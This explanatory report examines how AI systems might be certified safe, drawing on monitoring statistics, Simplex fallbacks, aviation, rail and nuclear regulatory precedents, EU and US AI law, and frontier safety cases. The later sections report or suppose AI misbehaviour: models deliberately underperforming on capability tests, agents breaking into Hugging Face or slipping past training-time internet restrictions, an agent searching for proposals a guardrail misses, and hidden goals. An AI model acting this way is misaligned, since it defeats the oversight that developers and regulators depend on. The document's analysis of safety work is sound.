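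In another experiment, limiting false alarms reduced detection much more. *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (2026) reports that a test with a guaranteed limit on false alarms detected artificial shifts in 17% to 67% of runs, depending on the data stream. A generic sequential test without that guarantee detected them in 79% to 89% of runs.

Monitors for deployed AI models often test a weaker assumption, that the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. *WATCH* (2025) extends this approach with weighted tests. Exchangeability suits a classifier that receives a steady stream of X-rays, but not an agent whose actions change what it sees next. It is also doubtful for a model that keeps learning while it runs, because the scores that the monitor tests come from that changing model. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines this failure.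 Kurečka and colleagues avoid the assumption by testing the model's prediction for each step given everything that happened before it, but this requires a model that makes such predictions.

### Harms that the data reveal too late

In the four-state machine, a Bayesian learner needed thousands of runs and about four accidents to notice that the chance of moving from Warning to Harm was higher than the certificate assumed. A test martingale would be nearly as slow. Moves from Normal to Warning are far more common, but even a perfect estimate of their frequency doesn't help estimate the chance of moving from Warning to Harm. If the error is a missing transition from Normal straight to Harm, the machine's table gives that move a probability of zero, so the monitor can detect the error after a single accident of that kind.

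Other harms take years to appear. If a solvent causes cancer after ten years, a monitor that counts each day without an injury as a success will gather ten years of evidence that the solvent is safe. The operator would do better to monitor something measurable sooner, such as the concentration of fumes, but this requires a theory that links the fumes to the disease.

The record of harm can also be false. The two theories discussed earlier differ only in whether harm means any explosion or only one that the laboratory's sensor records. Once the sensor fails, the record starts to make the wrong theory look more likely than the correct one.

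Suppose the two theories start with equal priors, the mass cut-off is 0.01 and the release threshold is 10%. The explosion sensor stops working, and the robot heats flasks that each have a 5% chance of exploding. Every record shows no explosion. The correct theory gives each such record a probability of 0.95, and the other gives it 1. After 90 heatings, the posterior of the correct theory falls below 1% and the guardrail drops it. Four or five flasks have exploded by then. From then on, the guardrail would approve a heating with a 60% risk of explosion, because none of its remaining theories counts an unrecorded explosion as harm.

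The cautious bound doesn't prevent this, because its theorem requires the data to come from the true theory. A test martingale that uses the same record would make matters worse by showing growing evidence that the model *overstates* the risk. The protection against tampering described earlier therefore covers only the robot's first attempt, and doesn't cover a sensor that breaks on its own. An operator would need a separate record that the robot can't affect, such as a count of the flasks the laboratory replaces.

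### Whether a general AI system has a safe fallback

For some tasks, a perfect fallback exists. A checker can confirm that a list is in order and complete before anyone uses it, and if the check fails, a slow program that has been proved correct can sort the original list again. For the water tank, the fallback is to drain it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that the safe controller in Simplex designs typically brings the system to a halt or uses classical control methods. *GURU* (2026) applies Simplex to a set of AI agents for engineering work, with a rules engine deciding when a validated solver or collision-avoidance algorithm should take over. This works because engineers have already validated a conventional program for each of those tasks.

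No validated program exists for many of the things a general AI system does, but its fallback only has to be safe and doesn't have to do the same job. For a system that answers questions, refusing to answer is usually safe, and the Scientist AI guardrail does this when it returns "no prediction". Stopping is much less safe for an agent that is halfway through reconfiguring a power grid or that controls a patient's ventilator. To certify that stopping is safe in those cases, an engineer would need a model of the grid or the patient, and the alarm may have gone off because that model is wrong.

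The monitor may also share the AI system's mistakes, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends combining different algorithms or sensors instead of running copies of one learned component. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that some verified properties cannot be monitored at all, and that a monitor's reliability is limited by the process that turns raw signals into events. For example, a rule that a robot must keep two metres from people is easy to monitor with a reliable way to detect people. If the monitor relies on a neural network for this, it will miss a violation when the network fails to detect the person.

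Thousands of copies of an AI system can run at once, and if they share a world model, they can pool their evidence, which is an advantage over a single machine. For example, 1,200 copies could produce the 1,200 observations in the earlier example by acting once each. But a fault in the shared model would by then have affected every copy, and the operator would have to stop them all quickly.

The most practical arrangement is probably to let an agent act freely where people can undo the results, and to delay actions they cannot undo. For example, an email system could hold outgoing messages for an hour so that an alarm could still stop them. The operator could then notice mistakes in thousands of reversible actions before the irreversible ones took effect. But this works only if both kinds of action depend on the same part of the world model. If an agent files a million documents without an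 error, that is almost no evidence about whether its model of chemical reactions is accurate.

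## How aviation, rail and nuclear regulators have accepted proofs and probabilities

Regulators of aircraft, railways and nuclear power stations have to judge a system before it enters service, because nobody can undo an air crash or a reactor accident. They generally treat random failures differently from design faults. Pumps wear out at random, and engineers can measure how often by running many of them, so regulators set a numerical target for such failures. A mistake in a program is a design fault, present in every copy from the start. For these faults, regulators usually ask for evidence of how the developers worked and what analysis they did, and in some cases for a proof. The main exception is a British nuclear reactor whose regulator accepted a failure probability for software.

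### Why aircraft software has no failure rate

The best-known target is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998), in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, explain where it came from. They belonged to a study group that advised the British authorities on nuclear safety and examined other industries for comparison. The reasoning had three steps:

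- Commercial aircraft had about one accident per million flying hours.
- The authorities decided that failures of aircraft systems should cause at most a tenth of these, or one in ten million hours.
- An aircraft has about a hundred critical systems, so each may cause at most one in a billion.

The figure therefore reflects how safe flying already was, and nobody chose it because engineers could demonstrate it.

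The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current US guidance, ties the permitted probability of a failure to the severity of its effects.

| Severity | Typical result | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
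| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

"About" is fairly generous, since a calculated figure up to three times the limit can still pass in the last two rows.

Suppose a catastrophe requires two valves to fail, and the backup valve can fail unnoticed. The FAA generally wants the probability of such a hidden fault to be at most one in 1,000. If the backup fails once in 100,000 hours, mechanics have to check it at least every 100 hours. The main valve may then fail no more than about once in a million hours, which makes the chance of both failing 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in a billion per hour. This arithmetic is convincing because manufacturers have records of how often valves fail.

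The FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. A calculation alone is generally not enough to show the FAA that a failure is extremely improbable. The agency also considers it infeasible to estimate how often crews and mechanics make mistakes.

The calculation also excludes software errors. The FAA defines a failure as an event that stops a part from working as intended, and says design errors may cause failures but do not count as failures. When a system is too complex to test exhaustively, developers rely on *development assurance*, a planned set of activities that gives adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors. These activities must be more rigorous when the possible consequences are worse.

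For software, the activities come from the standard DO-178, now in its third revision, DO-178C. Level A, the strictest, covers software whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Littlewood and colleagues counted more than 60 objectives in the previous version. About 60% of them concerned the development process, such as planning, documentation and control of changes. Developers must also trace every test back to a requirement. If FAA staff find a fault in the software, they treat it as a sign of a weakness in the process and expect the company to correct both.

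The FAA cannot do all this checking itself, so it appoints engineers, many of them employed by the manufacturer, who report directly to it. Littlewood and colleagues thought that these engineers' close knowledge of the project outweighed the risk that they would lack an outsider's fresh viewpoint. They recognized that the engineers could have divided loyalties, but thought a conflict of interest less likely because the engineers are not supposed to manage the projects they check. This argument looks weaker since the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, after which Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of these engineers.

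Meeting DO-178 does not guarantee any particular failure rate. In the 1990s, the standard's users agreed that nobody could measure a rate of one failure in a billion hours, and some concluded that software should instead be required to have a failure rate of zero, supported by a deterministic argument. Littlewood and colleagues understood this to be Boeing's position. It amounts to claiming that the program is perfect without giving a probability that the claim is true.

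### When a proof may replace a test

Proof contributed little at first, as Boeing's 777, which entered service in 1995, shows. Its main flight-control computers ran about 250,000 lines of code. The supplier, GEC-Marconi Avionics, wrote formal specifications for some of the critical algorithms, which revealed problems in a few of the simpler ones. Proving those simpler algorithms correct was less useful and took a great deal of expert labour, and attempts on more complex algorithms produced nothing useful. Boeing got more from compiling the program with three different compilers. It found about ten bugs in each, and none seemed to occur in more than one.

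Airbus used formal methods as part of the evidence for certifying its A380. According to the slides of *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), persuading the authorities to accept this was difficult, even though the DO-178 standard already mentioned formal methods as an alternative. Partly because of this experience and partly because of growing unease about the limits of testing, the committee revising DO-178 set up a formal methods subgroup in 2005. The subgroup's work led to DO-333, RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), which sets out which objectives change when a developer uses proof.

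Suppose a function must keep the rudder angle between −25 and 25 degrees. A tester might try commands of −40, 0 and 40 degrees, while a proof covers every possible command. But testers also have to show that their tests exercised all of the code, and a proof has no equivalent because it doesn't run the code. If the function also contained a forgotten line that centres the rudder whenever a maintenance switch is on, the proof would still succeed, since zero is within the limits. A tester who measured coverage would notice that no test had reached that line.

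DO-333 therefore replaces the coverage measure with other objectives. Developers have to show that the requirements are complete, that no output depends on an input it shouldn't (here, the rudder must not depend on the maintenance switch), and that the program contains no surplus code. These objectives guard against incomplete specifications like the one that let an empty list pass in the sorting example. According to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, a combination of proof and human review can meet them.

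A proof about source code also doesn't cover compiler errors. The magazine describes a way to test for them. The developers compile the proved properties into the program as checks and run the integration tests, in which a compiler error would very probably make a check fail. They then recompile the program without the checks and confirm that the outputs are identical.

Moy and Ledinot report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that Dassault Aviation and Airbus applied the new guidance in a production-like environment. Both companies found it cost-effective, mainly because it saved time on work they had to repeat whenever the software changed. This evidence is about cost, since comparing accident rates would take far more flying than any one program does. Proof replaces only part of the testing, and the finished computer still has to pass its integration tests.

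### Reading a probability off an integrity level

Many industries follow IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment that contains electronics or software. It defines four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). For a system that acts only when something goes wrong, each level corresponds to a range for the probability of failure on demand.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
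| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

For hardware that fails at random, an engineer can calculate the probability of failure and look up the matching safety integrity level (SIL). For software, the designers instead decide which level they need, and the standard recommends development and checking techniques for it, with stricter ones at higher levels. The dispute is over whether a developer who has followed the SIL 3 techniques may claim that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

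Littlewood and colleagues thought that nobody could justify this inference. Two teams might follow the same techniques equally carefully, and one might produce a perfect program while the other leaves a fault that appears on one demand in 50. Learning what the techniques usually achieve would require the failure records of many programs built with them. The study group saw some sense in requiring more effort where a failure would do more harm, but concluded that relaxing the requirements at lower levels generally had unpredictable effects. It also concluded that meeting a standard could not by itself show that a system was fit for use.

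The second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, describes the software side of a safety integrity level as "systematic capability", a measure of confidence that the equipment meets the requirements of that level. This is a more modest claim about software, but the standard keeps its table of probabilities, and readers can easily take a number for the software from it. A level is better understood as a rule for how much effort to spend.

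### Proofs on railways and in security products

Railway reliability targets have been even less plausible than aviation's. Littlewood and colleagues found a draft European standard that illustrated its target for signalling with one failure in 100 billion hours for each element, or about one in 11 million years. They suspected that whoever derived the target had ignored the many things that can prevent a signalling failure from causing an accident. None of the railway suppliers they examined tried to confirm such figures by statistical testing.

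Some French suppliers relied on proof. In the *B method*, developed by Jean-Raymond Abrial, the engineer begins with a short mathematical description and gradually turns it into a program. For a railway, it works roughly like this:

1. State the safety rule: no two trains are ever on the same section of track.
2. Describe each operation, such as "move a train to the next section if that section is free".
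3. Prove that if the rule holds before an operation, it holds afterwards.
4. Replace the abstract list of occupied sections with something a computer can store, such as a row of ones and zeros, and prove that every step of the new version matches a permitted step of the old one.
5. Repeat until the description is detailed enough for a tool to translate it into code.

GEC-Alsthom began using formal methods in 1988 and used them for train protection on the Cairo and Calcutta metros. The best-known use of formal methods in rail is on line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998 with driverless trains. Matra Transport developed the line's safety-critical software with the B method, a formal method, including about 86,000 lines of generated code. Its engineers did not run unit tests on the proved parts, and reported that later testing found no errors in them.

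A driverless metro is unusually well suited to proof because engineers can write a world model of it with few omissions. The trains run in a closed tunnel, doors at the platform edge keep passengers off the track, and the operator owns everything that moves. An automated car on a public road operates without these controls.

Littlewood and colleagues report that the regulators also required the file of proofs produced by the tool Atelier B and read through it. Experts reviewed the mathematical rules built into the tool, because one false rule could have allowed it to accept a false proof. This concern was similar to today's concern about bugs in Lean's kernel, and people did the second check.

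The 2011 edition of EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, highly recommends formal methods and formal proof at the two highest integrity levels. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique has to explain what replaced it, so a developer can still reach the highest level with other combinations of techniques.

In computer security, independent laboratories evaluate products at one of seven levels under an international standard, the *Common Criteria*. Level 7, the highest, requires a formal model of the product's security policy, a formal specification and a formal high-level design, with proofs connecting them, as well as thorough testing by the laboratory. It does not require a proof that the code follows the design. The proof of the seL4 kernel does cover the code, although an evaluation also examines matters outside the proof, such as how the product reaches the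 customer. No level includes an estimate of the probability that the product will be broken into, because attackers do not choose their inputs at random.

### Putting numbers on a nuclear plant

Nuclear regulators have used probabilities the most. In a *probabilistic risk assessment*, analysts list the events that could start an accident, trace what would happen if each safety system worked or failed, and multiply the probabilities along each path. For example, if a fault requiring an emergency shutdown occurs once a year, the main shutdown system fails once in 1,000 demands, and an independent backup fails once in 10,000, the reactor would fail to shut down about once in ten million years.

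The first full probabilistic assessment of nuclear reactor risk was the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen. It concluded that nuclear accidents posed a very small risk to the public compared with other risks. A 1978 review chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

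The accident at Three Mile Island two months later restored interest in the method. The accident began with a small loss of cooling water, a kind of accident the study had emphasized while regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks. The study's ranking of dangers therefore proved more useful than its estimate of the total risk. In 1986, the Commission adopted safety goals, one of which is that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. The Commission uses risk assessments alongside engineering rules that require backup systems and safety margins.

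### Sizewell B

The most detailed record of a regulator assigning a failure probability to software comes from Sizewell B, a reactor on the English coast that began operating in 1995. Its designers wanted computers to detect dangerous conditions and shut the reactor down. Four redundant channels ran identical copies of the program, which protected against a computer failing but not against an error in the program. The designers therefore added a second shutdown system that used no software.

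Hansard's *Sizewell B* records that in October 1991 a minister told Parliament that the nuclear inspectorate would not allow the software to operate until the company had made an acceptable safety case. That year, the inspectors said they were prepared to treat software as failing less than once in 10,000 demands if it met every part of a strict special procedure. They judged that nobody could practicably demonstrate a failure rate of one in 100,000, partly because formal methods were not yet ready for industrial use.

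The safety case needed much less than this limit. It required the software system to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands and the hard-wired backup no more than once in 10,000. Analysts could vary these figures in the risk assessment to see how much they affected the risk of the whole plant. Because of the backup, they mattered less than one might expect.

The inspectors accepted a failure probability of one in 1,000 for the software, based on the quality of the development process, analysis of the finished program and tests of the complete system. The operator, Nuclear Electric, also set up an independent assessment team and put about as much effort into this checking as the developer had put into building the system. The work included a mathematical analysis of the completed code, described in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System*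 (Ward, 1993). Two Nuclear Electric engineers also presented a way to show that the contents of the memory chips matched the source code, to guard against compiler errors.

Critics wanted another kind of test, in which a simulator would generate emergencies with the frequencies expected in real operation. About 4,600 simulated emergencies without a failure would give 99% confidence in a failure probability below one in 1,000. At five minutes each, they would take about 16 days of computer time. The same confidence in a probability below one in 10,000 would take 46,000 tests and about 160 days. The critics wanted stronger grounds for believing the figure of one in 1,000, not a better figure. Littlewood and colleagues could find no objective principle for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary.

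Conservative Bayesian inference, some of it developed by the same researchers, now gives a way to calculate how much such tests would add. The inspectors in the 1990s had to rely on experience. They judged that software of this quality was good enough for a figure of one in 1,000, and the size of the backup's contribution made that figure easier to accept.

### Britain's limits today

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now licenses British reactors, still applies a limit like the one from 1991. According to ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the lowest failure probability that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system is one in 10,000 demands. Without a strong justification, the claimed probability should be no lower than about three in ten, so the safety case can hardly rely on the software.

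To claim more than that, a company needs evidence of both *production excellence*, meaning that it built and tested the software to current standards, and *independent confidence building*, in which people who did not build the system examine it with different techniques. For the UK EPR, a more recent reactor design, ONR records that independent confidence building covered statistical testing, static analysis and checks on the compiler. ONR now highly recommends statistical testing, so the critics of the Sizewell decision have largely won that argument. The industry paid for research into statistical testing at the University of Bristol between 2001 and 2017, according to REF 2021, a national assessment of university research.

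ONR also warns its inspectors about combining small claims. A company might credit each of four minor control systems with preventing nine accidents in ten and conclude that together they prevent all but one in 10,000. But if the systems share a software fault, they might all fail at once. ONR therefore limits their combined credit in one accident sequence to preventing about nine accidents in ten. Where a company needs several different safety systems for the most important functions, ONR expects at least one of them to work without a computer.

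Such caution can distort a nuclear risk model, because most of the model's figures are best estimates while the software figure is often a pessimistic limit. ONR's researchers studied this problem and found that analysts lacked guidance on estimating software reliability. They warned that software failures could artificially dominate the results. A company might then spend money on a risk that appears large only because of the pessimistic limit, and neglect a valve that is more dangerous.

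### Machine-learned components

In 1998, Littlewood and colleagues advised against using neural networks in high-integrity systems, because their behaviour can be unpredictable and their recommendations are hard to validate. Regulators now expect to receive applications that involve neural networks and have begun to write rules.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024 and turned it into a formal proposal in November 2025. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. Developers have to define the conditions in which the neural network will operate, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and estimate how well its measured performance will carry over to new data. The network must not keep learning in service. EASA calls this *learning assurance*,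 by analogy with development assurance.

This differs from DO-178 in giving a learned component a measured error rate, because a network that recognises runways in photographs will certainly make some mistakes. But by the rule of three, even a test with 100,000 independent photographs and no errors supports a bound of only three in 100,000 per photograph, which is far from one in a billion per flight hour. A designer who wants to use the network for a critical function therefore has to surround it with conventional safeguards, such as the verified backup controller of a Simplex design.

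Car manufacturers have a similar document, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It extends the industry's existing safety standards to AI and calls for a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, supported by evidence about the data, the training and the behaviour of the whole vehicle. Like EASA's guidance, it does not allow manufacturers to infer a failure probability from compliance with the process. Both documents are too new to have a record of use like that of DO-178 or the B method.

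### What the precedents offer certificates and posteriors

The table shows what each regime accepted and how much experience came first.

| Regime | What it accepted | Experience beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Proof in place of some software tests | Use on the A380 before the 2011 supplement |
| French metros | Proof in place of unit tests | Ten years of formal methods in train protection before line 14 |
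| US nuclear | Risk calculations for whole plants, alongside engineering rules | Eleven years from the first study to the safety goals |
| Sizewell B | One failure in 1,000 demands for software | Little with software of this kind, but a backup without software |

The aviation and rail cases support guaranteed-safe AI most directly, because they show that regulators will accept a machine-checked proof about a component with a clearly defined job. A small proved gate around an AI agent would resemble the train protection software if engineers could describe its surroundings as completely as a metro's. These cases set no precedent for a proof whose world model covers human behaviour or biology. Proof has not removed the numerical limits either. ONR's limit applies to each individual computer-based safety system, so a gate certified to fail once in a billion demands would probably get credit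 for only one failure in 10,000. ONR says that better techniques could eventually justify a lower figure.

A Scientist AI has weaker precedents. Regulators accept probabilities for valves because many valves have failed, and for whole plants because engineers can inspect and dispute every step of the calculation. At Sizewell, people judged how reliable the software was. No regulator in these cases relied on a complex program's own estimate of the risk.

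However, a regulator could treat the guardrail as an ordinary safety system and ask how often it misses a dangerous action. If the guardrail blocked all 4,600 dangerous proposals in a test, testers could be 99% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 proposals of that kind. This would be far easier than checking whether a one-in-a-million estimate is calibrated, because every test case would be dangerous. The result would not cover an agent that searches for proposals the guardrail misses, so the developer would probably still need a backup of a different kind.

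Frequent changes would make either approach harder to license. At the Darlington nuclear station in Canada, the authorities could not approve changes to the shutdown software after it entered service, because nobody could feasibly show that a change would not make it less reliable. AI developers release new models every few months. If the proof covers only the gate, they can replace the model behind it without repeating the proof, but a new version of a trained predictor is a new safety system and would have to be tested again from the start.

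## What AI regulators and safety cases could use now

Unlike aircraft makers and reactor operators, companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, generally do not need a regulator's approval before a system enters service. Laws in the European Union, California and New York leave companies to assess the risks themselves and give officials powers to check on them. None of these laws requires a proof of safety or sets a maximum probability of harm.

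### What companies have to show

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), these are currently models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

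One way to comply is to follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. Bengio co-chaired the work on its safety chapter. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they can use a word such as "unlikely" instead of a figure. Commitment 4 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires them to set criteria for acceptable risk and use these to decide whether to develop or release a model. The criteria are mainly capability levels, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, though companies may add risk estimates.

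A company could cite a proof under the EU's GPAI Code of Practice, because the Code's examples of safety measures include techniques that give high-assurance quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour. But nobody has decided how much such a guarantee would count. The Code's term "risk assurance" refers to a job within the company, not a mathematical result. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists it among four responsibilities that a company must assign.

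*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information later that month, some of them about safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company that gives misleading answers risks a fine, and the Commission can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient. In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Officials could use these powers to ask for the evidence behind a risk estimate.

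California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what they would do about it. The law defines a catastrophe by its size, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident, but sets no probability. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the California law and the EU's rules on systemic risk.

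Companies use similar tests in their own policies, typically requiring stronger safeguards if a model's evaluation results exceed a capability threshold. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". The company's leaders decide whether the risks meet that standard, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee.

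OpenAI has since proposed something closer to a licensing test. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They do not specify who would enforce this or what would count as adequate.

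### How a safety case is built

Companies could answer that question with a *safety case*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a report that argues step by step, citing evidence, that the risks of using a system for a particular purpose are acceptable. In sketches of such cases, Anthropic judged that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety was probably infeasible, but thought a safety case should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

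Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI published a template in 2024 for arguing that a model cannot help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack. The main claim is that "deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It rests on two smaller claims: the model gives no significant help with conventional attacks, even with its safeguards removed, and it creates no risk of new kinds of attack. A developer would support the claim about conventional attacks in four steps:

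1. List the plausible attackers, their targets and the ways they could cause harm.
2. For each, choose test tasks that a model would have to manage in order to be of real help, such as finding a flaw in a certain kind of program.
3. Test the model with tools and prompts at least as good as an attacker would have.
4. Show that it fails the tasks.

Each step can be wrong. If the tasks are harder than what an attacker needs, the model could fail them all and still help the attacker. It could also fail deliberately. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a step a *defeater*, and the developer has to answer each one or admit that it remains.

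*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calls this an inability argument. In a *control* argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause harm but claims that safeguards prevent it. In a *trustworthiness* argument, the developer claims that the system would not cause harm even though it could. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer of similar models can hardly claim that those models are unable to attack computers, so it needs one of the other two arguments. Proofs are most useful in a control argument, because many of the safeguards around a model are conventional software.

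### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment.

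The documentation has to cover how the company trains the model to behave as intended, how it confines the model, and how it monitors what the model does. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the company would then put it through several checks:

- Another member of staff writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to reply.
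- The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- Auditors get enough access to check the claims.
- If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

The dissent and the individual vetoes are useful because a team that wants its run to continue is badly placed to find the flaws in its own argument. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development or release.

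The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but did not think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about their reliance on lists of risks, which cover only what somebody has thought of. Certificates and posteriors have the same weakness, as in the example where nobody had listed the Volatile theory. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That would give developers far more data, because attempts should be much more common than successes.

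### Putting a number on confidence

A safety case ends in a claim that is rarely certain. Barrett and colleagues compare this claim to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts a sunny day, and her past predictions of sun were right 19 times in 20, her claim deserves 95% confidence.

A claim can also include a probability. For example, a developer might be 90% confident that a model poses no cyber risk, but 95% confident that the chance of serious harm is at most 1%. With the x + y − xy formula, the worst-case risk is 10% for the stronger claim and about 6% for the weaker one. The weaker claim gives better assurance here because the developer has less doubt about it.

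To estimate the confidence, Barrett and colleagues applied Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method to part of the cyber template. The assessor first checks that the main claim follows if every supporting claim is true, then looks for defeaters (reasons the argument could be wrong) with help from outsiders whose job is to find flaws. Finally, the assessor gives each of the lowest-level claims a probability and combines the probabilities.

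They combined the probabilities in two ways. The part they examined had seven components, all of which had to be true. If the components are independent, the assessor can multiply their probabilities. Otherwise she can add up the doubts, which covers the worst case. To be 95% confident in the whole,

- multiplying requires p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993
- adding doubts requires 7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.993.

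For 95% confidence in an argument with seven components, each component needs about 99.3% confidence, which Barrett and colleagues think would be very hard to achieve for judgements about the future. With 90% confidence in each, overall confidence would be 48% if the confidences are multiplied and 30% if the doubts are added and subtracted from 100%. A complete safety case has many more components, and with 100, each would need about 99.95% confidence.

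Separate arguments for the same claim might help. Two independent arguments that each deserve 90% confidence would together give 99%. But if both relied on the same tests and the model had deliberately underperformed on them, both would fail.

One way to estimate the probabilities for the components is the *Delphi method*, in which experts give estimates separately, read one another's reasons and revise their figures over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with language models, so that an outsider could repeat the process and read the reasoning. The resulting figures are easier to reproduce than those of a human panel but not necessarily more accurate, because language models learn from much the same text and could all make the same mistake. It is not yet known whether independent human assessors would arrive at similar figures for the same frontier safety case, so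 for now a single confidence figure is weak evidence of what another assessor would conclude.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that quantifying confidence is difficult but that trying to do it improves the safety case. Assessors who have to write down their doubts can see which one matters most and work on it first. No standard yet specifies how developers of frontier AI should measure confidence. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, which could write one.

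### Claims that could carry a proof or a probability

A safety case combines many kinds of claims, each suited to different evidence. The table sorts some claims a developer might make about a current system by the kind of evidence that suits them.

| Claim | Best evidence available | What stays in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the sandbox can reach the network only through listed channels | Proof | Whether the list is complete, and whether the hardware leaks |
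| An agent cannot use a tool without permission | Proof | Whether the permission rules forbid the right things |
| Nobody has altered the stored records of what agents did | Cryptographic check | Whether the records are complete |
| Training pauses if nobody answers an alert in time | Proof | Whether the monitor raises the alert |
| The monitor catches known kinds of misbehaviour | Measured catch rate | Misbehaviour of new kinds |
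| This request will lead to harm | Estimated probability | Calibration for rare harms |
| The model has no hidden goal | Neither proof nor probability | Nearly everything |
| Releasing the model will not contribute to a catastrophe | Neither proof nor probability | Nearly everything |

The rule about alerts shows how small a useful proof can be. Suppose a timer starts at zero when an alert goes out, and the software checks every second whether somebody has answered. If somebody has, it cancels the timer. Otherwise, it adds one if the timer is below the limit and stops the run if the timer has reached the limit. The timer starts below the limit and none of these steps can take it past, so it never passes the limit while the run is active. A checker can confirm this for every possible sequence of events. The trusted base still includes the clock and the command that stops the machines.

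Proofs about a sandbox are harder but resemble what engineers have already done for seL4. The difficulty is writing a specification that covers every route by which data can leave. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions during training and used a public chatbot. A proof that agents could not open a web page would not necessarily have ruled this out, because data can also leave by other routes, including the lookups that turn a web address into a number. OpenAI now cuts its training clusters off from the internet and has its strongest models try to break out. Such tests can find routes missing from a specification, which a proof cannot do, but a proof covers every possible attempt on the routes that are specified.

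Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked detailed permission rules for AI agents third among security priorities. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a start-up that makes oversight tools for agents.

Cryptography is enough to detect changes to stored records. OpenAI recommends write-once storage. A developer could also attach to each record a cryptographic digest calculated from that record and the previous digest. An auditor who keeps the latest digest can recalculate the chain, and any change to an earlier record will produce a mismatch.

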